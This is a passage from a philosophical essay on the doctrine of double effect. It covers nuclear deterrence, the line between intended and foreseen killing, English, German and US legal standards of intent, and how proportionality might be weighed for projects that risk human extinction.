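This is close to the argument from double effect, but it has trouble with the requirement that the bad effect not be a means to the good one. McGray quotes the Jesuit John Langan, who says that a government should be deterred by "the possibility that its adversary may act immorally". If that possibility keeps the enemy from attacking, it is part of how the policy works, much like the danger of a doomsday machine, which its owner needs his rivals to fear.

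Grisez thinks the bishops' kind of compromise is impossible. He argues that the deaths of millions are an essential part of the harm the United States threatens, so they cannot be side effects, even if every missile is aimed at a military target. He also argues that a country cannot tolerate its own deterrent until everyone disarms, because in Catholic moral theology people tolerate the wrongdoing of others, and a country that keeps its deterrent is still choosing the wrong itself.

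Finnis, Boyle and Grisez (1987) develop this position at length in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* and conclude that deterrence is unjustifiable. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, they wanted the West to give up its deterrent even though they expected Soviet domination to follow, with the fate of Poland or Czechoslovakia as the worst case. They did not claim that this would have better results than keeping the weapons. Johnson, in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, finds the book compelling but wrong. He objects that it merges a principle with historical and prudential origins into an absolute command not to kill the innocent.

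### Quinlan's flies and Wicker's bees

Michael Quinlan, a senior British defence official and a Catholic, tried to defend the nuclear strike itself. As Wicker reports his view, Quinlan admitted that a strike would unavoidably kill innocent people, but held that their deaths could be a side effect and "morally tolerable". He compared this to a motorist whose windscreen kills flies. The motorist is driving down the motorway, and the flies' deaths are no part of that action.

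Wicker changes the story so that a friend asks the motorist to collect flies on his windscreen for research. The law permits killing flies but forbids killing bees, and anyone who drives down that motorway will hit both. Wicker argues that the motorist cannot excuse the bees' deaths as a side effect, because killing them is part of doing what his friend asked. Similarly, a submarine commander ordered to explode a nuclear bomb at the naval headquarters near Murmansk cannot obey without killing the families who live there. If a net kept out most of the bees, the deaths of the few that got through could be a side effect, and the question would be whether their number was proportionate. Wicker knows of no comparable way to shield most civilians from a nuclear bomb.

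The argument proves too much, because if knowing that civilians will die were enough to make their deaths intended, the tactical bomber would be no better than the terror bomber. Fred has no use for bees, and the commander would destroy the headquarters just as well if the families were away. Wicker also defines a side effect as something the agent is not answerable for, whereas the doctrine holds people answerable for side effects through the proportionality condition. His demand for a net makes more sense as a strict form of the minimisation requirement.

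Quinlan's defence has a different weakness, which concerns the threat rather than the strike. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, Sagan (2023) recalls a critic who told him that reducing collateral damage would weaken deterrence. Sagan replies that if the United States uses the damage to deter, it is not collateral. So even if the deaths near Murmansk would be a side effect of the strike, they may be part of the means by which the threat deters. Quinlan's defence therefore requires that the loss of the headquarters alone would deter the enemy.

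### Threats that spare civilians

Sagan thinks such a policy is more practical now than it was in the Cold War. Half of the early Polaris submarine missiles would have exploded more than a mile from their targets, whereas newer weapons are far more accurate and can be much less powerful. The US government also now says that the law of armed conflict governs its nuclear plans, and that it will not intentionally target civilians. Sagan wants the government to threaten an enemy's armed forces and leaders, never to attack civilians in reprisal, and never to plan a nuclear strike where a conventional one would work.

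A government that sincerely followed these rules would not intend to kill innocent people, so the Deontologist's Argument would not apply to it, but it might still endanger them. Kavka had considered a similar policy and warned that an enemy could move its most valuable targets into cities. If the policy deterred less reliably than a threat to kill enemy civilians, it could even leave those civilians in more danger. Sagan acknowledges that threatening leaders might make them fear a first strike, but he prefers that risk.

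*The Challenge of Peace* treated deterrence as a way to prevent war, but *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) points out that Russia used nuclear threats to shield its war of aggression in Ukraine. A threat made for an unjust end fails the proportionality condition whatever its targets are. But a contributor to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings October 2024* (2024) argues that abandoning deterrence would invite aggression and cause more suffering to innocent people than keeping it. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, the political scientist Joseph Nye maintains that some risk is unavoidable, since weapons that nobody could ever use would not deter.

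### From intentions to risks

In a 1982 article, the philosopher Douglas Lackey tried to condemn deterrence without relying on anyone's intentions. He estimated that a two-sided nuclear war would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. Deterrence would therefore save lives only if it made a two-sided war less than one-fifteenth as likely as a one-sided attack would be after disarmament, and he did not believe it did.

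In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey (1985) moves from this utilitarian argument to a deontological objection to the risk that nuclear states impose on other people. He calculates that five nuclear states had about a third of the world's population, so two thirds of humanity lived in countries that bore the danger without imposing any in return, which he suggests is unfair.

People accept some risks from others, such as the risk from traffic. Lackey assumes that American drivers kill 20,000 people a year and that a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States. At that rate, drivers would take 10,000 years to kill as many people. On these figures, deterrence imposes fewer expected deaths than driving only if the chance of such a war is below 1 in 10,000 a year, and Lackey doubts that anyone could honestly believe the chance is that low.

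He also argues that a 1% chance of killing a hundred people is equivalent to the certain death of one. If a dictator either executes one person chosen at random from a hundred or holds a draw with a 1% chance of executing them all, each person's risk is 1% either way. But if those hundred people were the whole human race, the single execution would leave ninety-nine survivors, while the draw might leave none.

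In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), McMahan explains why this difference matters. Defenders of deterrence often argued that because people may risk their lives for freedom, a whole society may too. McMahan replies that each person may be willing to die only if they assume that others will survive. If everyone dies, there will be no future generations either.

It is hard to say why that would be bad for people who never exist. McMahan starts from the judgment that it is wrong to create someone whose life will be worse than nothing, because this harms that person. If so, creating someone with a good life benefits them, and there is some moral reason to do it. He recognizes that this alone would make failing to settle a second planet about as bad as extinction, if both prevented the same number of future lives. So he adds that extinction would end the development of human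 culture, and that expecting it would take away the meaning of many present activities.

He notes that most scientists thought a nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone. But he thinks a war that left far fewer people alive, and with far worse lives, would still be much worse than Soviet domination. He concludes that the United States should prefer disarming to keeping its current deterrent, as long as this would not raise the chance of domination by significantly more than it lowered the chance of war.

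Kavka preferred to minimise the chance of *any* disaster when nobody has reliable figures. Some invented figures show how the two principles can conflict, if the two disasters cannot both happen:

| Policy | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the deterrent | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Disarm unilaterally | 3% | 10% | 13% |

Kavka's principle favours the deterrent, because it carries the lower total probability of disaster. McMahan's favours disarming, because that makes the worse disaster much less likely. McMahan's approach seems better when one of the disasters could be extinction, since Kavka's ignores how bad each disaster is. A follower of double effect would consider this reasoning under proportionality. The prohibition on killing does not cover people who would have been born later, because a war does not kill them.

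### Other extinction risks

The Cold War debate shows that premise 2 of the argument from double effect is too narrow. A government with missiles aimed at cities does not intend extinction, but it may conditionally intend to kill millions of innocent people, which is enough to violate the prohibition. An absolutist should therefore ask whether a dangerous project involves *any* intended killing.

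Unlike nuclear deterrence, most dangerous technology does not involve a conditional intention to kill. The vaccine laboratory has no crew under orders to release its virus, so the Deontologist's Argument and Kavka's paradox don't apply to it. McMahan's principle about risking wrongdoing applies only if somebody might later misuse the virus on purpose. Kavka distinguishes deliberately risking killing from risking deliberately killing, and the laboratory normally does only the first.

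Lackey's objection applies to laboratories as well as missile bases, because people can complain about a danger whether or not anyone intends to harm them. McMahan's insistence on the potential victims also applies to both. In both cases, the danger is hard to measure. *Reconsidering the Morality of Deterrence* (2012) notes that nobody can objectively measure the risk that deterrence will break down, because such a catastrophe lies outside experience and official secrecy prevents independent scrutiny. Outsiders face much the same problem when a company keeps its safety tests private.

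The justification for running the risk of nuclear war may not apply to a laboratory. Defenders of deterrence could say that it prevented the war people feared, so disarming might have made that war more likely. A laboratory can make a similar argument only if its vaccine protects against a comparable threat. If it seeks a cure for a mild disease, or a profit, it has to explain how that good could be proportionate to a risk to everyone.

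## Objections to the line between intended and foreseen killing

Defenders of double effect think that a laboratory that endangers everyone for the sake of a vaccine is in a better moral position than a zealot who hopes to kill everyone, even if both create the same risk. That is true only if intention affects what people may do. Some philosophers say intention affects only what we should think of people who act on it. Others accept that intention can matter, but point to unintended killings that seem as bad as murder. Both objections threaten premise 1 of the argument from double effect, that the absolute prohibition on killing covers only intended killing.

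### Should a pilot examine his own intentions?

Suppose a pilot in a just war asks whether he may bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. He might be a tactical bomber who wants to destroy the facility, or a terror bomber who wants to kill the children and is aiming at the facility only because hitting it will make the explosion big enough to kill them. Either way, he will drop the same bombs and kill the same children.

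The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines telling a pilot that whether he may carry out a raid depends entirely on what he would be intending. She calls this reply a "queer performance" in a passage that McMahan quotes in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009). She thinks the reasons for and against the raid are facts about the world, such as what it will achieve and whom it will kill, and the pilot won't find them by examining his own intentions.

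Thomson also describes a patient who is dying in great pain, and the only drug that would relieve it will also kill him. He wants the drug, and his doctor, who dislikes him, relishes the thought of killing him. Thomson thinks this shows something bad about the doctor, but not that it would be wrong for her to give him the drug. It would be strange to make the patient wait for a kinder doctor to come on duty. In another case, Alfred wants to hasten his dying wife's death and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson says he may surely give it to her.

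### Scanlon's explanation

In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000), T. M. Scanlon suggests that many people think intention affects whether an act is permissible because they confuse two uses of a moral principle. People can use a principle before acting to identify which considerations should decide what they do. Afterwards, others can use the same principle to criticise how they decided.

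For example, a man breaks a promise to make more money. Looking back, we might say he was wrong to put profit before his word. But if he had asked beforehand why he shouldn't break it, the answer would have been that he had promised, with no mention of his motive.

Scanlon treats terror bombing similarly. The rules of war make an exception to the ban on deadly force when an attack serves a military objective, the attackers take care to spare civilians, and the expected deaths are proportionate. Killing civilians to lower morale is not a military objective, so the exception doesn't apply. The terror bomber reasons badly because he thinks it applies, but the raid is wrong because it lacks a justification.

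Scanlon extends the idea beyond war. A driver hears on the radio that a car carrying medicine has broken down, and that a patient will die unless the driver stops to restart it. The driver also knows that five people need transplants, and that the patient's organs would save them if the patient died soon. Most people think the driver must stop. Under double effect, this is because he would otherwise intend the patient's death. Scanlon instead argues that the duty to rescue has no exception for cases where other people would benefit from the death. Such an exception would treat each person's body as a resource on which everybody has an equal claim.

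Scanlon leaves open whether intention sometimes makes an act wrong. In one of his examples, a man tells a friend his strategy for winning an election, and she lets him go on talking even though she secretly intends to run for the same office. Her intention seems to make this wrong, but Scanlon thinks the basic wrong is letting him speak under a false impression.

### Replies on behalf of intention

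McMahan replies to Thomson that people don't have to inspect their own intentions to decide what is permissible. A conscientious pilot usually has no settled intention until he has worked out what he may do. The terror bomber already intends to frighten the enemy by killing children, so his question is whether he may drop the bombs *for that reason*. He may not, because frightening the enemy doesn't justify killing children, as Thomson would agree.

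Advice of this kind can also change what a pilot does. Moschella points out that a tactical bomber will choose a time when fewer civilians are nearby, if he can. A tactical bomber who learned that the hospital would be empty by midnight would wait until then, while a terror bomber would hurry to attack before it emptied. This difference is hidden in Thomson's example because she stipulates that the two raids turn out exactly the same.

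Alfred's case is harder to judge because he has a false belief. McMahan distinguishes what is permissible given the facts from what is permissible given the agent's beliefs or evidence. Alfred may give his wife the cure given the facts, but not given his belief that it is poison. McMahan even thinks that if there were no other way to get the medicine to her, we should encourage Alfred to give it to her, although he would believe he was murdering her.

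McMahan thinks preventing wrongdoing matters very little compared with preventing harm. If he could save either 100 people from being pushed off a cliff by a murderer or 101 others from stumbling off one, he would save the 101, assuming the murderer could do no more harm afterwards. A regulator who can stop only one of two projects should presumably reason the same way, and stop a careless laboratory with a 2% chance of causing extinction rather than a zealot with a 1% chance, even if only the zealot intends to kill.

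In later work, Scanlon added that permissibility concerns what an agent can choose, and that nobody can choose what to see as a reason. McMahan replies with the case of a man who could save a stranger's life with almost no sacrifice. He would gain nothing by it, so her need is his only reason to save her, but he doesn't see it as one. Scanlon's argument seems to imply, wrongly, that he can't choose to save her and therefore does nothing wrong by letting her die.

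Frances Kamm, another critic, doubts that the bomber's victims have a right that he act only for good reasons, because the bombs do them the same harm whatever his reasons. McMahan answers with his Altruistic Killer case. You could save a man from a murderer, but only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you have no duty to do it. You then realise that the man's organs could save several other people and that the murderer might damage them. So you shoot the man in the head first, and the recoil breaks your bones anyway. He is no worse off, since he was about to die, yet most people think he had a right that you not kill him. Kamm and Thomson also think that killing is often worse than letting die. If a victim can object to being killed by one person rather than another when it makes no difference to his fate, it is less clear why he can't also object to the killer's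 reasons.

McMahan also attacks Scanlon's rule about military objectives. Suppose the enemy holds regular referendums on the war and will surrender if support falls below a certain level, and a bomber kills enough of the war's supporters to bring that about. The killings frighten nobody and lead directly to victory in a just war. McMahan argues that military advantage has no value of its own, so if killing civilians on the way to it can be permissible, it is hard to see why killing them on the way to victory itself is not. Moschella objects more simply that Scanlon needs to explain why only military targets can justify deadly force, but just assumes it.

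Scanlon has a possible answer. He suggests, more broadly, that exceptions to the ban on killing cannot normally rest on the advantages that other people would gain from someone's death. This constraint would rule out the referendum bombing, but it also brings Scanlon's view very close to double effect, since someone who kills to gain those advantages normally intends the death.

Scanlon's remaining objection is that nobody has explained *why* intention should matter. McMahan mostly relies on how well the idea fits with our other convictions, and concedes that it might not have occurred to him if he were designing morality from scratch. Stuchlik's *Intention and Wrongdoing* (2022) offers a more direct explanation based on solidarity with other human beings. Intentionally harming someone expresses a desire for that person to be harmed, which is incompatible with solidarity. A critic could say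 that the reason not to bomb a child is the child herself, not a standard of solidarity. But the standard may explain why aiming at the child is worse than reluctantly endangering her.

These replies are good enough to justify keeping the distinction. They don't show that it is important enough to support an *absolute* ban, and McMahan doesn't try to show that.

### What would be left of an absolute ban

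According to McMahan, people who reject the relevance of intention must accept terrorism in some circumstances, become pacifists in practice, or find another way to distinguish terrorism from just war. Bennett took the first option, allowing that terror bombing may be "morally all right" if the bomber is troubled by the deaths and looks for less lethal alternatives. Thomson has leaned toward each of the first two options at different times. She once condemned terror bombing mainly because she thought it did not work, but later decided that a bystander may not divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, a view that McMahan thinks would rule out almost any modern war.

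An absolutist who gave up on intention would face a similar choice:

- **Extend the ban to foreseen killing.** Premise 1 would then be false, and a project that was sure to end humanity would be absolutely wrong whatever its purpose. But so would mass vaccination, and the problem of risk would come back.
- **Give up the absolute ban.** Extinction risks would then be open to weighing, along with everything else, and the argument from double effect would have no prohibition to avoid.
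- **Adopt something like Scanlon's constraint.** The ban would cover killing whose justification depends on what other people gain from the deaths.

Under the last of these, the vaccine laboratory's position would be much the same, because nobody's death would help it make a vaccine. Premise 1 would need rewording, but the argument could continue.

The laboratory's work might still be harder to justify on Scanlon's view than under double effect, which only requires the laboratory to show that it has a proportionate reason. Scanlon starts from a general prohibition on acting in ways that one can reasonably expect to kill people, and allows only exceptions that are part of principles nobody could reasonably reject. Someone who could be killed by the laboratory's work but will never need its vaccine has an obvious reason to reject an exception for it.

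### The merchants and the gravediggers

The other objection accepts that intention can matter but denies that a lack of it makes killing any less serious. The classic example is Foot's case of merchants who knowingly sold poisonous cooking oil, which she says really happened. She counts the merchants as murderers, just like the gravediggers in her example who wanted the deaths.

Foot does not present this comparison as a refutation of double effect. She says its supporters need not find "the least difference" in wickedness between the merchants and the gravediggers, because they claim only that intention sometimes affects whether an act is permissible. It does not affect permissibility here because earning a living is not a good enough reason to kill innocent people, whether on purpose or as a side effect.

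The original merchants are as wicked as the gravediggers, but they are wrong to sell the oil because their reason is so weak. If there were a famine, and the oil were the only food left and would kill one in a thousand of the people who ate it, selling it with a clear warning could be right. The gravediggers would have no such excuse even if their own children were starving and more funerals would pay for their food, because Foot says that nobody may commit a murder to feed his starving children.

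Moschella discusses a pair of arson cases that isolate the difference in intention even better. Alan is paid to burn down a house and knows that someone inside will die. Bobby is paid to kill the person inside and does it by burning down the house. Both regret the death but want the money more. Moschella thinks they are equally culpable, and that callous disregard for a side effect can be as bad as intending harm, or worse. Stuchlik's account of solidarity has a similar result, because reckless harm also violates solidarity.

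Someone who risks eight billion lives for a bonus could be as bad as a murderer, even without intending to hurt anyone. This challenges the view that a lack of intent to harm at least partly excuses a dangerous project.

### Anscombe on unintended murder

Anscombe wrote in 1961 that murder is "the deliberate killing of the innocent", either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Read by itself, this seems to rule out unintended murder, but *Mr. Truman's Degree* allows for it. In that earlier pamphlet, which opposed Oxford's decision to honour the president who had ordered the bombing of Hiroshima, she wrote that an air force is certain to kill some innocent people even if it attacks military targets as carefully as it can. She didn't consider this killing murder, but added that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder".

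In *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*, Stuchlik (2024) uses Anscombe's later essays and unpublished papers to reconstruct a fuller theory of murder. In this theory, intentionally killing the innocent is the "hard core" of murder, but there is also a "penumbra" of unintended killings that count as murder. The penumbra has no sharp boundary. Examples include a man who burns down a house, perhaps for the insurance money, without caring whether anyone is inside, and the father in Plato's *Euthyphro*, who left a labourer tied up without food or shelter and watched with indifference as he died of exposure.

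Other unintended killings are clearly not murder. Anscombe adapted a real case in which a thief named Smith drove off with stolen goods while a policeman clung to his car. Smith zigzagged until the policeman fell into oncoming traffic and died. In Anscombe's version, Smith is heroically driving a bomb out of town and has no time to explain. The policeman is blocking his view, so Smith swerves to throw him off, knowing that this could kill him. If the policeman dies, nobody would call Smith a murderer.

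Anscombe therefore replaced the traditional conditions of double effect with a more modest "principle of side effects", which is only that the prohibition on murder does not cover *all* unintended killing. Someone who causes a death has to account for it, and a good account of an unintended death may include the disaster that the act prevented. No such account is available for the hard core of murder, the intentional killing of innocent people. Anscombe would say that a philosopher who defends killing one innocent person to save five is trying to justify murder.

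So premise 1 is false on Anscombe's view, because the absolute prohibition covers some unintended killing. But it is unclear how much this changes. We usually have to ask whether an unintended killing was necessary and proportionate before we can tell whether it was murder. By the time the prohibition applies, we have already weighed the benefits, so it is absolute only in the sense that no *further* benefit could excuse the killing. The merchants and the arsonist fall under it because their acts fail something very like the proportionality condition. An opponent of extinction risk therefore can't use this prohibition to avoid arguing about whether the risk is proportionate.

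If unintended killing can be murder, this makes two practical differences. The first is that the charge against an agent who wrongly runs an extinction risk becomes much graver. He can't say that he merely misjudged a trade-off, since if people die he may be a murderer. The second concerns people who avoid finding out how dangerous their work is. Anscombe counts ignorance as voluntary when someone could and should have discovered the truth but was careless, or preferred not to know. A laboratory director who cancels a safety study because she fears the result therefore has no excuse, unlike a man who pours his wife petrol that he reasonably believes is gin.

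Anscombe also considered a rule that leaves less room for weighing. Suppose the explorers trapped in the flooding cave can escape by moving a rock instead of using dynamite, but the rock will crush the stuck man's head. They don't need his death, but Anscombe thought that moving the rock would be murder if his death was certain, or very likely, "from the nature of the case". Stuchlik objects that this rule might also make it murder to bomb a military target with civilians next to it, which double effect traditionally allows. If Anscombe's rule is right, a project that was almost certain to cause extinction would be murderous however noble its purpose, but the rule would not apply to a project with a 1% risk of extinction.

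### Near-certainty in English law

Legal systems have had to draw these lines for actual defendants, and they disagree about how likely a death must be. The table shows how three well-known categories would apply to someone who knowingly takes a 1% risk of killing everyone without wanting anyone to die. (Nobody would be left to hold a trial if the worst happened, but the classification is still informative.)

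| Legal category | How likely death must seem | If everyone dies | If everyone survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual certainty (England) | Virtually certain | Not murder, though perhaps manslaughter | Not attempted murder |
| *Dolus eventualis* (Germany) | Possible and not entirely remote | Intentional homicide, if he accepted the deaths | Attempted homicide, if he accepted the deaths |
| Extreme indifference (US Model Penal Code) | A substantial and unjustifiable risk | Murder, if taking the risk showed extreme indifference to human life | Reckless endangerment |

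In England, murder requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury. Anscombe complained in 1961 that the law reportedly did not usually distinguish intended consequences from foreseen ones. The courts have since considerably narrowed the circumstances in which a jury may treat a foreseen consequence as intended. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a father had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the baby. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intention if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this test was too broad and replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Where a defendant did not aim at death or serious injury, a jury may find that he intended it only if it was virtually certain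 to result from his actions and he knew this.

In English law, foreseeing a 1% or even a 50% risk of death falls far short of what murder requires if the defendant does not aim at death, whether the risk is to one person or eight billion. If the defendant does aim at death, there is no minimum probability. A sniper who shoots to kill with a 1% chance of success is a murderer if the shot kills the target.

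An absolutist might copy this rule by forbidding any attempt to kill the innocent and any unintended killing that is virtually certain. This would rightly forbid a project that was bound to end humanity, but it would also forbid mass vaccination, which is virtually certain to kill at least one person.

English law itself accepts that a good enough reason can sometimes justify an act that is virtually certain to kill. In 2000, the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate the conjoined twins Jodie and Mary, although the operation was certain to kill Mary, who depended on her sister's heart and lungs. Without the operation, both would probably have died within months. Two of the three judges thought that the surgeons would intend Mary's death in the sense used in *Woollin*, but that the operation would still be lawful.

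### Accepting a possible death

Many civil-law countries count a killing as intentional if the killer foresaw that death was possible and accepted it, a standard called *dolus eventualis*. In a German case from 1955, two men planned to rob an acquaintance by choking him unconscious with a leather strap, but decided this might kill him and took a sandbag instead. When the sandbag burst, they used the strap, and he died. The Federal Court of Justice upheld their murder convictions because, although they had not wanted him to die, they had accepted that risk for the sake of the robbery.

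The probability can be quite low. In 1988, the same court considered the case of a man who knew he had HIV and had unprotected sex without telling his partners. The chance of infection from any single encounter was small, but the court still upheld a conviction for attempting to cause them bodily harm. It accepted the trial court's finding that he had no intention to kill, although the disease was then usually fatal. The outcome depended on his attitude to the danger as well as its size.

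By this standard, a 1% chance of killing everyone could be enough for intent. A director who writes in a memo that a 1% chance of extinction is a risk worth taking seems to have accepted the deaths. Another director who gives the same estimate but seriously trusts that nothing will go wrong would be guilty only of negligence. This result is uncomfortable because it may favour the director who has thought less carefully about what the estimate means.

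Someone accused of risking extinction could also argue that he had not accepted that outcome, because it would have killed him too. A South African court accepted a similar argument in 2013. Jacob Humphreys, a minibus driver, had driven around the barriers at a level crossing, and a train had hit the minibus and killed ten children. The court found that he had foreseen the danger but had not reconciled himself to it, partly because his own life was at risk and he had made the same manoeuvre safely before. It replaced his murder convictions with convictions for culpable homicide.

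If that reasoning applied generally, almost nobody who risked extinction could have *dolus eventualis*. But people sometimes accept a risk to their own lives along with everyone else's. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the murder convictions of two men who had killed another motorist while racing through Berlin, partly because the trial court had not properly considered the danger to the racers themselves. After a retrial, the court upheld one man's murder conviction in 2020. The danger to the driver is therefore relevant but inconclusive evidence of his attitude.

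### Extreme indifference to life

American states that follow the Model Penal Code, an influential 1962 model statute, can convict someone of murder for a reckless killing that shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Recklessness here means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so the defendant need not want or accept anyone's death. This kind of murder is the closest legal counterpart to Anscombe's penumbra.

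The code gives no minimum probability. In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (Pennsylvania, 1946), a teenager put one bullet in a five-chamber revolver, held it against a friend's side and pulled the trigger three times, killing the friend. The court upheld the murder conviction and put the chance that the gun would fire at 60%. But courts don't require odds that high for recklessness. In *People v. Hall* (2000), about a skier who killed another by going too fast, the Colorado Supreme Court said that a risk well below 50% can be substantial. It gave the example of pulling the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in six chambers, and added that a low probability can be enough when the possible harm is very great.

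That last point matters most for extinction. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so a jury could hardly dismiss the risk as insubstantial. (*Hall* was a manslaughter case, and murder would also require *extreme* indifference.) Of the three categories, this one could most naturally treat a small risk of killing everyone as more serious than the same risk of killing one person.

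Even so, it would not condemn every 1% risk of extinction. The risk must also be unjustifiable, which depends on the purpose of the act and on what the agent knew. Someone who took such a risk for a bigger bonus would be an obvious candidate for a murder charge, but if taking it were the only way to avert a 10% risk of extinction, they might not even be reckless.

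## Proportionality when the side effect is extinction

The fourth condition of double effect requires a proportionately grave reason for permitting the harm. Most projects that might endanger humanity have a stronger justification than personal financial gain but a weaker one than averting a larger risk of extinction, so whether they meet this condition depends heavily on what "proportionate" means.

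The old textbooks of Catholic moral theology offered some guidance. Cataldo (2022), in *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness*, reports that they generally recognized five standards for judging how grave the reason has to be:

- how bad the effect is
- how far the effect depends on the act
- how close the effect is to the act
- how certain it is that the effect will occur
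- how strong an obligation the agent has to prevent it

How much the harm depends on the act presumably matters when the harm might happen anyway. A laboratory that studies a virus already circulating in nature adds less danger than one that makes a new virus. A laboratory that might leak a virus is closer to the harm than a journal that publishes a method somebody else could misuse. A safety officer whose job is to prevent leaks needs a stronger reason to permit a leak than a visiting electrician does.

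The harm of extinction could hardly be worse, which makes an act that risks it harder to justify, but the probability is usually low, which makes the act easier to justify. The list includes no rule for weighing badness against certainty.

Without such a rule, "proportionate" can be read very loosely or very strictly. Walzer (2020), in *Proportionality and Responsibility*, describes a German tank factory in a working-class neighbourhood during the Second World War. Stopping the tanks was so important that the Allies could plausibly have called almost any number of civilian deaths "not disproportionate". In recent wars against insurgents, critics have applied the idea much more strictly. When the target is one fighter hiding in a village, even a few civilian deaths seem too many, and Walzer complains that proportionality then works like pacifism. He would require attackers to take positive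 steps to spare civilians, even at some risk to themselves.

### Weighing expected deaths

The obvious way to make the condition more precise is to compare expected benefits with expected harms. If p is the risk of extinction and D is the world's population, about 8.2 billion, the expected number of deaths is p × D.

Many people also think that harms count for more than benefits of the same size. They would not accept killing one person as a side effect of saving one other, though they might accept it to save five. A multiplier, k, can represent this harm-benefit asymmetry. A project then passes only if

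B > k × p × D

where B is its expected benefit, measured in lives saved or in something equally good. If k is 1, a death counts the same as a life saved. If k is 10, the project must save more than ten lives for every death it can be expected to cause. (This is not Quinn's extra weight for harm that comes from deliberately involving people. It applies to side effects too.)

| Risk of extinction | Expected deaths, and benefit needed if k = 1 | Benefit needed if k = 10 |
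|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.2 million lives | 82 million lives |
| 1% | 82 million lives | 820 million lives |
| 10% | 820 million lives | 8.2 billion lives |

Suppose a new vaccine would save 500,000 lives a year. If developing it carried a 0.1% risk of extinction, the vaccine would take more than 16 years to make up for the expected deaths when k is 1, and 164 years when k is 10. With a 1% risk, it would take 164 years when k is 1 and 1,640 years when k is 10.

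The bottom right-hand figure is the number of people alive. Once the risk reaches 1 in k, a project could not satisfy the proportionality condition even if it were certain to save every living person from death.

But weighing can also be surprisingly permissive. Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live. A 1% risk of extinction then shortens that person's expected life by 0.4 years, or about five months. If we count only years of life, and k is 1, so that the benefit need only exceed the expected harm, a drug that gave everybody an extra six months would justify a 1% chance of killing them all. With k at 10, the drug would have to add a little over four years. Most people would find either result shocking, probably in part because the calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

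### Adding future generations

McMahan's case for caring about future generations was that extinction prevents good lives and ends the development of human culture. To include the lives in the calculation, let N be the number of people who would otherwise be born and w the weight that each of them gets, from 0 to 1. The requirement becomes

B > p × (kD + wN)

The multiplier k applies only to people now alive, because it is doubtful that never being born harms anyone.

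If about 130 million people continue to be born each year, 100 billion will be born in about the next 770 years, and 130 trillion in the next million years. The table shows how large the benefit must be if k is 1 and future people get full weight.

| Risk of extinction | Counting only the living | Adding 100 billion future people | Adding 130 trillion future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.2 million lives | 108 million lives | 130 billion lives |
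| 1% | 82 million lives | 1.08 billion lives | 1.3 trillion lives |
| 10% | 820 million lives | 10.8 billion lives | 13 trillion lives |

In the right-hand column, changing k from 1 to 10 makes little difference. A risk of about 1 in 16,000 would outweigh saving everyone on Earth. Even if each future person counted for only a hundredth as much as a living one, the limit would be about 1 in 160. These figures depend on a guess about how long humanity would otherwise survive, which affects them more than anything else in the formula.

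Future people can also benefit from a risky project. If a space agency fires a device at an asteroid, and both the asteroid and the device could cause extinction, the size of the future largely cancels out of the comparison. Proportionality then depends on whether the device lowers the total risk of extinction.

The multiplier k gives strange results here. If we count only the living, a k of 10 would forbid the agency to run a 2% risk to remove a 10% risk. By the same reasoning, a surgeon could not perform an operation with a 2% death rate on a patient who had a 10% chance of dying without it. Giving harm extra weight makes the most sense when some people are harmed for the sake of others. When the same people face both dangers, k should be close to 1.

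### Fairness instead of weighing

Finnis, Grisez and Boyle object to weighing extinction against other outcomes because they think the basic human goods have no common measure and so cannot be added up. This objection also applies to much smaller harms, unlike that of people who refuse to weigh extinction because they think it is infinitely bad. In *Natural Law and Legal Reasoning*, Finnis (1990) compares a judge who wants the single right answer to a hard case with a reader who wants the American novel that is both the most romantic and the shortest. He thinks the lack of a common measure is a far worse problem for moral choices in general.

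Moschella allows that the number of lives saved can decide a choice when nothing else distinguishes the options. If a runaway trolley will kill either five strangers or one, saving the five achieves everything that saving the one would, and more. But the count is not enough to decide if the one is the driver's eight-year-old daughter, or if the five are escaped murderers.

The Jesuit theologian Richard McCormick, who favoured weighing, answered that people do manage to compare such goods. When they go to war for freedom, they show that they are willing to sacrifice lives for it. In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez replies that these people make the comparison by choosing, whereas a moral judgment is supposed to come before the choice and guide it. Finding the reason afterwards is rationalization. His objection is a fair warning about k, since anyone who already wants to go ahead can pick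 a value that permits it.

On this theory, a reason is proportionate if accepting the side effect violates no other moral norm, and usually the relevant norm is fairness. Grisez gives the example of a doctor who accepts harsh side effects for his patients but would not approve the same treatment for his loved ones. Moschella asks whether an air force would still bomb a target if its own citizens or captured soldiers lived beside it. If not, the raid is unfair to the people who do live there.

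Extinction creates an unusual difficulty for this test. The doctor fails it because he spares his own family, but a laboratory director who endangers everyone endangers his family too. If he is happy to take the chance himself, he may conclude that he is treating everybody alike. The test works better if he also imagines that somebody else is in charge and somebody else will benefit, and asks whether he would accept the same risk from a rival laboratory, in a country he distrusts, for a vaccine he will never receive. Similarly, a government is being unfair if it considers a 1% risk reasonable when it imposes the risk itself but an outrage when a foreign government does.

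Whether a risk of extinction is proportionate still depends on how a person feels about danger, as Finnis admits. A gambler will accept more risk than a cautious person. Someone with a fatal illness might accept a 10% risk of extinction for a cure, but a healthy child has no reason to.

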